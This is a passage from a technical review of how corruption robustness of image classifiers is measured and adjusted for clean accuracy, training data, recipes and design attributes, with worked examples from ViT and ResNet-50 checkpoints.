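|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 69.9 | 28.5 | 32.7 | −4.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 32.4 | +2.6 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalization | 73.4 | 35.7 | 38.0 | −2.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 40.5 | 37.9 | +2.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 41.6 | 42.8 | −1.2 |
| DenseNet-169 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 41.9 | +4.8 |

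Taori and colleagues conclude that a different architecture does not make a model much more robust than its clean accuracy would suggest. That conclusion fits the ImageNetV2 results well, but on corruptions, model families with equal clean accuracy still differ by about five points in their data, which is enough for design attributes to matter. Effective robustness on corruptions is also a weak predictor of effective robustness to other kinds of shift. Among nonstandard models, its correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is only 0.24.

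The slope of the line depends heavily on AlexNet, which is far less accurate than the other 17 networks. Leaving AlexNet out raises the slope from 1.38 to 1.85.

Different architectures may not share the same line relating clean accuracy to accuracy under corruption. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues removed varying shares of the weights from three kinds of CIFAR-10 network and fitted a separate line to each kind. With conventional pruning, clean accuracy explained on average 96% of the variation in accuracy under brightness changes but only 16% under Gaussian noise. With a method that chooses at initialization which weights to keep, the average slope under Gaussian noise was −1.16, so networks with higher clean accuracy tended to do worse on noisy images. Even under smooth corruptions such as brightness and contrast, the three architectures only sometimes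 shared a line.

The slope can also be negative in theory. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant input features can be enough to reverse the usual correlation. It is therefore worth fitting a line for each corruption and checking its $R^2$ before adjusting for clean accuracy. Effective robustness computed from a line with an $R^2$ of 0.2 is little more than corrupted accuracy minus a constant.

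### Eight checkpoints under Gaussian noise

Eight base-size vision transformer checkpoints tested by Kim and colleagues make a convenient example. All use AugReg recipes, and they cover every combination of patch size (16 or 32 pixels), input resolution (224 or 384 pixels) and training data (ImageNet-1k alone, or ImageNet-21k first). Kim and colleagues added their own Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation between 20% and 44% of the pixel range, instead of using ImageNet-C's.

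| Patch | Resolution | Training data | Clean accuracy (%) | Noisy accuracy (%) | Retained (%) | Effective robustness (points) | Rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 224 | 1k | 79.15 | 62.21 | 78.6 | +0.7 | −375 |
| 16 | 384 | 1k | 81.10 | 60.23 | 74.3 | −3.6 | −152 |
| 32 | 224 | 1k | 74.90 | 58.44 | 78.0 | +1.7 | −506 |
| 32 | 384 | 1k | 78.75 | 59.65 | 75.7 | −1.4 | −354 |
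| 16 | 224 | 21k, then 1k | 84.53 | 71.19 | 84.2 | +2.9 | −65 |
| 16 | 384 | 21k, then 1k | 85.99 | 70.89 | 82.4 | +0.6 | +79 |
| 32 | 224 | 21k, then 1k | 80.71 | 65.31 | 80.9 | +1.9 | −327 |
| 32 | 384 | 21k, then 1k | 83.35 | 63.72 | 76.4 | −3.0 | +25 |

Kim and colleagues report the accuracies and rank differences. The effective robustness is calculated here from a line fitted to the logits of clean and noisy accuracy for these eight checkpoints (slope 0.82, intercept −0.625, $R^2$ = 0.77). For example, the checkpoint with 32-pixel patches, 224-pixel input and ImageNet-1k training has a clean accuracy of 74.90%, or a logit of 1.093. The line predicts a noisy logit of −0.625 + 0.82 × 1.093 = 0.272, or 56.8% accuracy. The checkpoint's actual noisy accuracy is 58.4%, so its effective robustness is +1.7 points.

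Because every combination occurs exactly once, the effect of an attribute is the average of four checkpoints minus the average of the other four. The four with 32-pixel patches average 61.78% under noise and the four with 16-pixel patches average 66.13%, so the larger patch costs 4.35 points. The same subtraction for each measure gives:

| Measure | Patch 32 instead of 16 | 384 pixels instead of 224 | ImageNet-21k first |
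|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy accuracy (points) | −4.4 | −0.7 | +7.6 |
| Drop (points, lower is better) | +1.1 | +3.1 | −2.5 |
| Retained accuracy (points) | −2.1 | −3.2 | +4.3 |
| Effective robustness (points) | −0.3 | −3.7 | +1.3 |
| Effective robustness (logits) | −0.02 | −0.16 | +0.06 |
| Rank difference (lower is better) | −162 | +218 | +275 |

Training data has the largest effect on noisy accuracy, large patches lower it, and resolution hardly matters. After adjustment for clean accuracy, resolution has the largest effect, and the patch effect is close to zero. Rank difference reverses two of the noisy-accuracy findings. The checkpoint with 32-pixel patches has the better rank difference but the lower noisy accuracy in all four matched pairs. ImageNet-21k pretraining worsens rank difference but raises noisy accuracy in all four of its pairs.

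The adjusted patch effect also varies in sign, which its average does not show. It is positive in the two pairs trained on ImageNet-1k alone and negative in the two pairs with ImageNet-21k. The adjusted resolution effect is negative in all four pairs. Eight checkpoints and one type of noise are enough to show how the measures behave, but not to establish the general effect of patch size or resolution.

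### The slope depends on the baseline models

In a balanced set like this one, the adjustment reduces to a single subtraction. If an attribute changes the clean logit by $E_0$ and the corrupted logit by $E_c$ on average, then

$$\text{adjusted effect} = E_c - b\,E_0$$

where $b$ is the slope of the line. The intercept cancels, because it is the same for both groups. A patch of 32 pixels changes the noisy logit by −0.195 and the clean logit by −0.215. With a slope of 0.82, the adjusted effect is −0.195 + 0.176 = −0.019.

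Different choices of baseline give very different slopes, and so very different conclusions about the same eight checkpoints:

| How the slope is chosen | Slope | Patch 32 | 384 pixels | ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0 | −0.20 | −0.03 | +0.34 |
| Line through the four ImageNet-1k checkpoints | 0.26 | −0.14 | −0.07 | +0.25 |
| Line through all eight | 0.82 | −0.02 | −0.16 | +0.06 |
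| Line through the four 224-pixel checkpoints | 0.95 | +0.01 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| One regression on clean accuracy and all three attributes | 1.60 | +0.15 | −0.28 | −0.21 |

The row with a slope of 0.26 follows Taori and colleagues in fitting the baseline only to models trained without extra data. With this baseline, pretraining on ImageNet-21k keeps most of its benefit, and large patches remain harmful. Including the pretrained checkpoints in the fit shifts the line towards them, and the slope then accounts for most of their advantage.

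In the last row, the three attributes explain about 99% of the variation in clean accuracy among the eight models, so the regression estimates the slope from the remaining 1%. This slope is steep and makes pretraining look harmful. A model zoo has more variation, but the same problem occurs to a lesser degree whenever the recorded attributes nearly determine clean accuracy.

A study should name the models that set its baseline, report the slope, and show the results for at least one other reasonable baseline. An easy test is to refit the baseline after adding or removing a few models with very low clean accuracy, such as AlexNet.

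### What rank difference counts

Kim and colleagues justify rank difference with a simple model. They assume that the accuracy of model $i$ falls roughly in a straight line as the noise level $\tau$ grows, $A_i(\tau) \approx p_i - \rho_i\tau$, where $p_i$ is its clean accuracy and $\rho_i$ is how fast it loses accuracy. Two models then swap places at

$$\tau^* = \frac{p_i - p_j}{\rho_i - \rho_j}$$

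For example, the ImageNet-1k checkpoint with 16-pixel patches has a clean accuracy of 81.10% at 384 pixels and 79.15% at 224 pixels, a lead of 1.95 points. Under the full noise, it loses 20.87 points at 384 pixels and 16.94 at 224 pixels, a difference of 3.93. If both accuracies fell linearly with noise, the 224-pixel version would overtake at 1.95/3.93, or about half the full noise. The rank difference is roughly the number of models that overtake a model minus the number it overtakes, so a model with a small $\rho_i$ should move up.

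The number of places a model can gain depends on its rank on clean images. A model ranked 129th can gain at most 128 places, while one ranked 1,075th can gain over a thousand. In each of the four pairs, the checkpoint with 32-pixel patches ranks 213 to 462 places lower on clean images, so it has more models to overtake. Kim and colleagues caution against reading a single rank difference as a measure of robustness and compare pairs of models instead, but the problem remains because the two models in a pair start from different ranks.

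Rank difference can contradict its own rationale. In both pairs with ImageNet-21k pretraining, the checkpoint with 32-pixel patches has the better rank difference but loses more accuracy than the one with 16-pixel patches. The losses are 15.4 and 13.3 points at 224 pixels, and 19.6 and 15.1 points at 384 pixels.

Kim and colleagues report rank improvements of up to 506 places in their abstract. The ViT-B checkpoint with that gain has 32-pixel patches, 224-pixel input and ImageNet-1k training, and its noisy accuracy is the lowest of the eight checkpoints. A negative rank difference is therefore not a reason to choose a network for noisy images. Their evidence for large patches also includes ResNets that they trained with different kernel sizes.

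### Confounder or mediator

Taori and colleagues call clean accuracy a confounder, a common cause that makes two things look related. That description fits some comparisons well. An earlier study by Gu and colleagues found a correlation near 0.95 between accuracy on colour corruptions and robustness on video frames. Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness and found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5. The earlier correlation was probably higher partly because more accurate networks do better on both tests, but the two studies also prepared the video data differently.

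Design attributes can themselves affect clean accuracy. For example, using 32-pixel patches lowers it. Clean accuracy is then a mediator, a variable through which the attribute acts, and adjusting for it removes that part of the effect. In the eight checkpoints, the larger patch lowers the noisy logit by 0.195 in total. On the line with a slope of 0.82, 0.176 of this drop passes through clean accuracy and 0.019 remains. A near-zero adjusted effect means that patch size affects accuracy on noisy images about as much as the loss of clean accuracy would predict, not that it has no effect.

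Whether to adjust for clean accuracy depends on the purpose of the study. Someone choosing a network for a noisy camera needs the total effect, because errors matter equally whether they come from noise sensitivity or from weaker recognition in general. The effect that remains after adjustment is more relevant to whether large patches filter out noise.

In a model zoo, clean accuracy also partly reflects unrecorded factors, such as longer training or better-tuned augmentation. These factors can raise both clean and corrupted accuracy, and they are confounders if they are more common with some designs than with others. Adjusting for clean accuracy removes some of their influence along with part of the attribute's own effect, and the two accuracies alone aren't enough to determine how much of each it removes.

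Adjusting for clean accuracy can also introduce bias. Suppose a study compares networks with equal clean accuracy but different patch sizes. Among the eight checkpoints, the closest pair is the one with 32-pixel patches, 224-pixel input and ImageNet-21k pretraining (80.71%) and the one with 16-pixel patches, 384-pixel input and ImageNet-1k training (81.10%). Under noise, they score 65.31% and 60.23%, so the larger patch appears to add five points. But the network with larger patches only reaches similar clean accuracy because it had more training data. That data also helps under noise, so the comparison wrongly attributes its benefit to patch size.

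Comparing networks trained on the same data with the same recipe avoids this mistake, so adjusting for data and recipe directly is safer than using clean accuracy as a substitute for them. Reporting each attribute's effect with and without the adjustment for clean accuracy shows how much of the effect accompanies better recognition in general.

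## Adjusting for training data and training recipe

Kim and colleagues tested five ViT-B/16 checkpoints under noise, and the checkpoints' accuracies spanned 17 points despite their shared architecture. ResNet-50 provides a larger set of checkpoints with the same architecture, because researchers have long used it to test new training methods.

### One ResNet-50, 48 ways to train it

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) scored 48 ResNet-50 checkpoints that differ only in training. They excluded any network with a modified architecture, even a different activation function, and any trained on images from outside ImageNet. They ran every model on the same system with the same preprocessing and did not resize or crop the ImageNet-C files. Their averages cover 19 corruptions, the usual 15 plus the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for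 tuning.

| Training method | Checkpoints | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 1 | 76.2 | 41.1 | 0.54 |
| Adversarial training, in 15 strengths | 15 | 54.5–75.8 | 28.8–42.1 | 0.53–0.57 |
| Special augmentation | 12 | 67.2–78.1 | 41.8–59.5 | 0.56–0.79 |
| Contrastive learning without labels, then a labelled final layer | 6 | 68.9–75.3 | 37.8–44.3 | 0.53–0.59 |
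| Artistically restyled images | 3 | 60.2–76.7 | 39.8–46.9 | 0.57–0.66 |
| Modern general-purpose recipes | 10 | 77.6–80.3 | 41.0–52.3 | 0.53–0.66 |
| Random convolution filters, never trained | 1 | 74.8 | 45.2 | 0.60 |

ImageNet-C accuracy ranges from 28.8% to 59.5%. Some of that spread follows clean accuracy, most obviously in the adversarially trained group, where retained accuracy hardly changes. But training can also change corrupted accuracy while clean accuracy stays the same. The checkpoint in the adversarial series with an attack strength of zero, which is an ordinary ResNet-50, scores 75.8% on clean images and 40.9% on ImageNet-C. The checkpoint trained with both the DeepAugment and AugMix augmentation methods also scores 75.8% on clean images but reaches 59.5% on ImageNet-C. The gap is almost 19 points, compared with about five between families of equal clean accuracy in Taori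 and colleagues' data. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain it, since the two ordinary ResNet-50s in the collection differ by 0.2 points.

How much a recipe helps also depends on the corruptions in the test. PixMix, an augmentation that blends training images with other patterned images, scores 53.0% on ImageNet-C and 59.5% on ImageNet-C-bar, which contains unfamiliar corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix scores 59.5% on ImageNet-C and 51.3% on ImageNet-C-bar, so the ranking of the two recipes reverses.

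Longer training is associated with better scores in this collection. Three checkpoints from the contrastive method MoCo v3, trained for 100, 300 and 1,000 epochs (passes through the training images), score 37.8%, 42.0% and 43.5% on ImageNet-C. Their retained accuracy also rises, from 0.55 to 0.58.

Smaller choices about the training schedule also matter. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, found that the early layers of a ResNet-18 respond most similarly to clean and corrupted images near the start of training, and less similarly later. They then trained ResNet-50s for 90 epochs and either froze the early layers partway through or reset them to an earlier state and continued at a lower learning rate. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 42.5% with freezing and 43.1% with resetting. Resetting combined with strong augmentation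 gave 46.5%. In the same comparison, VOneNet, which replaces the first layers with a module modelled on the visual cortex, scored 40.3%, and a network with fixed Gabor filters at the front scored 37.5%. Both schedule changes, which a model's name would not reveal, gave higher accuracy than either change to the first layers, though Yang and colleagues were testing their own method, which tends to favour it.

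### ImageNet-1k against ImageNet-21k

Pretraining on a larger dataset usually helps. Hesse and colleagues compared 14 CNNs and 16 transformers that were available both with ImageNet-1k training and with ImageNet-21k training:

| Networks | Clean accuracy, 1k | Clean accuracy, 21k | Retained accuracy, 1k | Retained accuracy, 21k | p-value for retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.2 or more |
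| Transformers | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.75 | between 0.05 and 0.1 |

Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of corrupted accuracy, which rises from about 55% to 60% for the CNNs and from 56% to 63% for the transformers. Neither gain in retained accuracy is significant at p < 0.05. The paper uses looser thresholds than usual for its asterisks, with one for p < 0.2, two for p < 0.1 and three for p < 0.05.

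The weak significance may be due more to the test than to the effect. Architectures differ a lot in retained accuracy, and that variation hides a modest gain unless the test is paired, using the difference between the two versions of each architecture. For example, MobileNetV3-Large retains 0.52 of its accuracy with ImageNet-1k and 0.56 with ImageNet-21k. Both values are 0.15 below the corresponding CNN averages, but the gain of 0.04 equals the average gain. Hesse and colleagues mention a t-test but don't say whether it was paired.

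The pairs also differ in architecture and training recipe. The ImageNet-21k partner of the original ResNet-50 is a BiT network, which uses group normalization. One of the ImageNet-21k transformers, EVA02-B/14, was trained by self-supervision before it saw any labels. So the 0.04 and 0.06 reflect ImageNet-21k pretraining together with some of the differences in architecture and recipe that usually come with it.

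### When the data changes the effect of the architecture

The benefit of extra training data can't be subtracted as a constant, because it differs between models. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared vision transformers with ResNets after pretraining on datasets of different sizes. With enough pretraining data, the transformers were at least as robust as comparable ResNets, but this did not hold for the smallest dataset, ImageNet-1k. Making the transformers larger also helped only with more data.

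Hesse and colleagues' individual scores show the same dependence on size. The web-trained networks in their table are image encoders from vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with captions. These encoders classify "zero-shot", by comparing an image with the class names.

| Training data | Base-size transformer, retained accuracy | Large transformer, retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|
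| ImageNet-1k, with labels | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 400 million web images (CLIP) | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| LAION-2B | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| DataComp-XL | 0.66 | 0.78 |

When trained on ImageNet-1k, the large transformer retains less than the base one, but when trained on any of the web datasets it retains more, by 0.09 to 0.12. The comparison isn't exact, because the large web-trained networks have 14-pixel patches and the others have 16-pixel patches, but the reversal is clear. Pooling all eight networks and subtracting one average for web data would give a single effect of size that describes neither group. A study needs to estimate a separate effect of size for each kind of training data, or analyze them separately.

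### Adjusting for accuracy on several reference sets

Effective robustness relies on clean ImageNet accuracy, which is a better guide to the general ability of a network trained on ImageNet than of one trained on the web. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, proposed adjusting for accuracy on several test sets that together cover the training distributions of all the models. With two reference accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, the baseline becomes a plane:

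$$\text{logit}\,\beta(a_1, a_2) = k + b_1\,\text{logit}(a_1) + b_2\,\text{logit}(a_2)$$

Effective robustness is still the actual accuracy minus $\beta$. As an invented example of the difference this makes, let $a_1$ be accuracy on ImageNet and $a_2$ accuracy on a labelled sample of web images, and let the plane have $k = -0.6$, $b_1 = 0.6$ and $b_2 = 0.4$.

| Invented data | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Web accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Predicted from ImageNet alone (%) | Predicted from both (%) |
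|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 76 | 40 | 48.2 | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| Trained on the web | 60 | 65 | 47.3 | 30.6 | 47.3 |

Suppose that among ImageNet-trained networks the web logit is always 1.56 below the ImageNet logit. A line fitted to those networks alone then has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1.22, and it predicts 30.6% accuracy for the web-trained network. The web-trained network has an effective robustness of almost 17 points relative to this line but none relative to the plane, because its accuracy on web images accounts for the whole difference.

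Shi and colleagues found a similar effect in real models. Zero-shot models like CLIP had shown large gains in effective robustness when ImageNet was the only reference, but the gains shrank when Shi and colleagues adjusted for several references. They studied natural shifts such as new photographs and sketches, so the result may not carry over to ImageNet-C.

The method also requires a test set of web images with class labels, which someone has to build because web images come with captions. If every network in the sample was trained on either ImageNet or web data, and the networks within each group are similar, the two accuracies barely vary independently and the data can't determine $b_1$ and $b_2$ separately. The method is best suited to comparing groups of networks with very different training data. For ImageNet-21k weights fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, it is simpler to record the pretraining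 set as a variable.

### Do web datasets already contain the corruptions?

Extra training data may lower corruption error by teaching a network more about objects, or simply by exposing it to the test conditions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *LAION-C*. ImageNet-C was meant to test images unlike those in training, but web-scale datasets already include blurred pictures and JPEG artefacts, so most of its corruptions are familiar to networks trained on them. Recent models have also begun to saturate ImageNet-era benchmarks. The paper's replacement benchmark, also called LAION-C, uses six distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to web-trained models. It is very difficult for current models, although the best of them now match or beat the best human observers.

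Li and colleagues acknowledge that saturated scores could mean either that the models generalize better or that their training data already contained the distortions. When a web-trained network beats an ImageNet-trained one on ImageNet-C, some of its advantage may therefore come from familiarity with the test distortions. This confounds a study of design attributes if web training is more common with some designs. Most of the web-trained encoders in Hesse and colleagues' collection are vision transformers, so a pooled analysis could attribute the effect of the training data to attention or to a plain, constant-resolution design.

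Pretraining on web data does not guarantee robustness to corruptions. In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) examined more than 200 models and found that vision-language pretraining was reliably associated with robustness to natural shifts but not to artificial ones such as noise, blur and compression. CLIP's ViT-L/14 kept 94% of its accuracy on the natural shifts and 68% on the artificial ones. A ViT-L/16 pretrained on 300 million images without captions kept 66% on the natural shifts and 71% on the artificial ones. CLIP's ResNet-50 kept 40% on the artificial shifts, compared with 47% for an ordinary ResNet-34.

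Hesse and colleagues' scores suggest the same for base-size transformers with 16-pixel patches. Seven versions from five research efforts, trained on six web datasets, retain 0.62 to 0.68 of their accuracy on ImageNet-C, and the version trained on ImageNet-1k with labels retains 0.66. If exposure to degraded web images were enough to make a model more robust, the seven should retain clearly more. However, they also differ from the supervised network in their training objective and classify zero-shot, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of exposure.

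A cautious study would analyse web-trained networks separately and score all networks on LAION-C as well.

### The A1, A2 and A3 recipes

Hesse and colleagues compared 19 CNNs under standard training and under A1, A2 and A3, three training recipes that Ross Wightman and colleagues published in 2021. The recipes combine a multi-label loss, heavier augmentation and newer optimizers, and run for 600, 300 and 100 epochs. Retained accuracy was 0.50 with standard training and 0.06, 0.06 and 0.04 with A1, A2 and A3. If correct, this result would matter more than any of the effects above.

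Gavrikov and Keuper scored the ResNet-50 versions of all three, and the two studies share several other ResNet-50 checkpoints:

| ResNet-50 checkpoint | Clean accuracy, Gavrikov and Keuper (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy, Gavrikov and Keuper (%) | Retained, Gavrikov and Keuper | Retained, Hesse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 76.2 | 41.1 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial training (matched by clean accuracy) | 63.9 | 33.7 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
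| A1 | 80.1 | 50.9 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 79.8 | 49.0 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| A3 | 77.6 | 41.0 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| DINO, self-supervised with a trained final layer | 75.3 | 39.6 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

The studies agree within 0.03 on the first two rows and disagree by a factor of ten or more on the rest. The different sets of corruptions can't explain the disagreement. A retained accuracy of 0.05 for A1 means the network classifies about 4% of corrupted images correctly. If that were the average over 15 corruptions, and the network classified every image correctly under the other four, the average over all 19 would be only 24%, less than half of the 50.9% that Gavrikov and Keuper measured. Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50, with the same clean accuracy of 80.1%, scored 46.4% on ImageNet-C.

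Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipes improve adversarial robustness but encourage overfitting to the training distribution. Gavrikov and Keuper's scores for ResNet-50 don't support this, since A1 and A2 retain more accuracy than the original recipe and A3 retains about the same. Gavrikov and Keuper also find that A1 beats the original recipe on ImageNet-R (40.6% against 36.2%) and on sketches (29.2% against 24.1%), while Hesse and colleagues report a large drop in robustness to such changes of style. The two papers therefore disagree on more than ImageNet-C. Neither explains the disagreement, and its cause can't be determined from the published numbers.

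Hesse and colleagues report similar scores for networks trained without these recipes. Under standard training, RegNetY-4GF has a retained accuracy of 0.02, while a smaller and a larger network from the same family have 0.52 and 0.60. ResNet-50d has 0.05 and SENet-154 has 0.09. Without these three low-scoring networks, the average for the standard-training group in the comparison above would be about 0.58 instead of 0.50. CLIP's ResNet-101 has 0.04, compared with 0.45 for CLIP's ResNet-50.

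These values affect other comparisons in the paper:

- Semi-supervised training appears to lower retained accuracy from 0.58 to 0.45, but the 13 semi-supervised networks include a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a ResNeXt-50 with scores of 0.05 to 0.07. Gavrikov and Keuper describe a ResNet-50 pretrained on the same 100 million extra images as generally better than the baseline.
- Self-supervised networks with only a trained final layer average 0.61, against 0.66 for supervised ones. Replacing the DINO score of 0.03 with Gavrikov and Keuper's 0.53 would raise the 0.61 to about 0.65.
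- The CNN side of the matched comparison with transformers includes RegNetY-4GF, which lowers the CNN average slightly.

The comparison of ImageNet-1k with ImageNet-21k seems less affected by near-zero scores, since few scores can be near zero when the averages are 0.67 or higher. But a single near-zero score among 14 CNNs would lower their average by about 0.05, more than the reported gain of 0.04.

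The main danger in reusing the published scores is that the A1, A2 and A3 recipes account for 57 of the 326 networks, all of them CNNs. A regression on the full collection would show ResNets, RegNets and EfficientNets doing very badly under corruption, and would attribute this to features they share, such as convolution and batch normalization. Until somebody has rescored these checkpoints, a study should leave them out or evaluate them again.

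### Holding training constant in a model zoo

Differences in training recipe add little error to a comparison of designs if they are unrelated to design. Across the ten modern recipes in Gavrikov and Keuper's collection, results on ImageNet-C have a standard deviation of 3.2 points. If a study compared 20 architectures that have some attribute with 20 that lack it, and drew each one's recipe at random from such a set, the recipes would add a standard error of $3.2\sqrt{2/20}$, or about one point, to the difference between the groups. Including more architectures would reduce this error.

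A systematic difference in training recipes doesn't shrink as a study includes more networks. ResNet-50 scores about 9.8 points higher on ImageNet-C with the A1 recipe than with its original recipe. If 80% of the networks with an attribute used a recipe like A1, but only 50% of those without it did, the difference in recipes alone would make the attribute appear to add about three points (0.3 × 9.8). Such an imbalance is likely because newer designs usually come with newer recipes.

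The most direct adjustment is to keep only checkpoints that share a dataset and a recipe. This is often possible in timm, but it limits the sample to architectures that someone chose to train that way. A shared recipe also doesn't affect all designs equally. In Hesse and colleagues' results, A1 raises the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 from 70% to 71% and that of ResNet-50 from 76% to 80%. The shorter A3 lowers ResNet-18 to 68% but raises ResNet-50 to 78%. The gap between the two architectures is six points under the original recipe, nine under A1 and ten under A3. An effect estimated under one recipe may therefore not hold under another, and repeating the analysis with two or three recipes is an easy way to check.

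In matched-pair comparisons, such as those by Hesse and colleagues, both models in a pair share a training recipe, but the recipe can vary between pairs. This works well for an attribute such as patch size, because several groups have each trained both versions with the same recipe. It works less well for normalization, because changing it often means using another group's network along with that group's training recipe.

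Retraining gives the most control but takes the most compute. Gavrikov and Keuper fix the architecture and vary the training, which also helps in judging the size of architectural effects. An apparent three-point effect of an attribute across a model zoo is about as large as the typical difference between two good recipes for the same ResNet-50, and much smaller than the 19-point difference between ordinary training and the best augmentation.

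## Fitting a regression on design attributes

A regression uses every checkpoint in the collection, including those with no partner for a matched comparison, and estimates the effect of each design attribute while holding the others fixed. This works only if the attributes vary separately across the collection.

### The equation

Each checkpoint $i$ is one row of data. The outcome $y_i$ is the logit of its accuracy on corrupted images, and the equation is

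$$y_i = k + \sum_j w_j x_{ij} + b\,\text{logit}(a_{0,i}) + d_{D(i)} + r_{R(i)} + g\log_2\frac{\text{res}_i}{224} + u_{F(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

| Term | What it records | Meaning of the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| $w_j x_{ij}$ | Design attribute $j$, such as 1 for layer normalization and 0 for batch | Difference in corrupted logit between networks that differ in this attribute and agree on everything else in the equation |
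| $b\,\text{logit}(a_{0,i})$ | Clean accuracy | Slope of corrupted accuracy on clean accuracy |
| $d_{D(i)}$ | Training dataset | Gain over ImageNet-1k training |
| $r_{R(i)}$ | Training recipe | Gain over a reference recipe |
| $g\log_2(\text{res}_i/224)$ | Input resolution | Change per doubling of the resolution |
| $u_{F(i)}$ | Architecture family | What members of a family share beyond the recorded attributes |
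| $\varepsilon_i$ | Nothing recorded | Remainder for this one checkpoint |

A coefficient of 0.10 on an attribute adds about 2.5 points of corrupted accuracy for a network at 50% and about 1.6 points for one at 80%. It is best to fit the equation for each group of corruptions and for the average, with and without the clean-accuracy term.

Attributes with more than two values, such as the token mixer, need one column for each value except a reference. Depth, width and parameter count usually enter as logarithms. Within a family, depth and width almost determine parameter count, so a regression with all three gives unstable coefficients. Hesse and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.85 between parameter count, memory use and number of operations across their 326 models, so including one of these measures is enough.

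If only one checkpoint uses a recipe, the recipe's coefficient fits that checkpoint exactly, and the checkpoint contributes nothing to the estimates for architecture. Merging rare recipes into broader groups, such as "heavy augmentation, 300 epochs or more", allows those checkpoints to contribute.

The family term $u_F$ can be a fixed or a random effect. Fixed effects give each family its own free coefficient, so the regression compares only members of the same family. That works for patch size, which varies among vision transformers, but not for attention, because every Swin network uses it and the Swin coefficient would absorb its effect. Random effects treat the $u_F$ as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. The regression can then estimate the effects of attributes that never vary within a family, but only by assuming that families' unrecorded strengths are unrelated to their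 recorded attributes.

The family term also depends on how a study groups its models. *Geometric Stability* (2026) sorted 170 timm models into 36 families and grouped them by training objective when it conflicted with architecture, so a vision transformer trained by CLIP went into the "CLIP" family. In a study of design attributes, this would put models with the same architecture but different training objectives into different families, mixing the effect of training into the family term. It is cleaner to group by architecture and account for the training objective in the dataset and recipe terms.

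### Bundled attributes

Plain vision transformers and classic convolutional networks differ in token mixer, normalization, stem and resolution. Suppose, hypothetically, that a study includes only these two types of network and that ViT-B/16 scores six points higher than ResNet-50 on corrupted images. A regression fits the data equally well whether it attributes all six points to attention, all six to layer normalization, or 1.5 to each attribute. Some statistical software drops columns in this situation and some divides the credit evenly among them, so the output may include a coefficient that the data cannot determine.

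Hybrid networks fill some of the gaps. The brackets in the table below show each network's stem, which is either a grid of separate patches or a convolution with overlapping windows.

| Token mixer | Resolution | Batch normalization | Layer or group normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | In stages | ResNet-50 (overlapping) | ResNet-50 with group normalization (overlapping), ConvNeXt (patches) |
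| Convolution | Constant | ConvMixer (patches) | Empty |
| Attention | In stages | LeViT (overlapping) | Swin (patches) |
| Attention | Constant | Empty | ViT-B/16 (patches) |
| Pooling | In stages | Empty | PoolFormer (overlapping) |
| Pooling | Constant | Empty | Empty |

Five of these networks form a chain in which each network differs from the previous one in one attribute. Starting from ResNet-50, the group-normalized ResNet-50 replaces batch with group normalization, ConvNeXt adds a patch stem, Swin adds attention, and ViT-B/16 adds constant resolution. A regression on these five networks can therefore estimate all four effects, but each estimate depends on a single pair of networks. PoolFormer provides a second comparison for the token mixer, because it has the same normalization type, stem type and stages as the group-normalized ResNet.

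Some steps in the table change more than the attribute listed. ConvNeXt also has larger kernels, a different block layout and a different activation function from ResNet-50, and if the regression has no columns for these, their effects end up in the coefficient for the stem. The last step changes the reach of attention as well as the resolution, because Swin's attention is local. Including several model families in each cell would make these extra differences less likely to correlate with an attribute.

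Attributes can also come bundled with training data. In this invented example, extra data adds 0.06 to retained accuracy and the true advantage of transformers is 0.02:

| Invented data | Share with extra data | Retained without it | Retained with it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs | 20% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.612 |
| Transformers | 70% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.662 |

The raw gap between the averages is 0.05, of which 0.02 comes from the architecture and (0.7 − 0.2) × 0.06 = 0.03 from extra data. A regression with a column for extra data recovers the 0.02, because both kinds of network occur with and without extra data.

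That correction makes the estimates less precise. If the other columns predict attribute $j$ with an $R^2$ of $R_j^2$, the variance of its coefficient grows by a factor of $1/(1-R_j^2)$, the variance inflation factor. With equal numbers of CNNs and transformers, the 70% and 20% shares raise the standard error by 16%. Shares of 95% and 5% would multiply it by 2.3, and with shares of 100% and 0% the coefficient could not be estimated.

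Size can also be confounded with pretraining. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) notes that pretrained vision transformers exist in only a few sizes, each from different pretraining recipes. The paper avoids the confounding by cutting smaller networks out of a single ViT-B/16, which keeps the pretraining sources the same at every size. Anyone working with public checkpoints has to rely on the recipe and dataset columns instead.

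### Checkpoints from the same family

Ordinary regression software treats every row as independent, although checkpoints from the same family have related errors. The problem is worst for attributes that never vary within a family.

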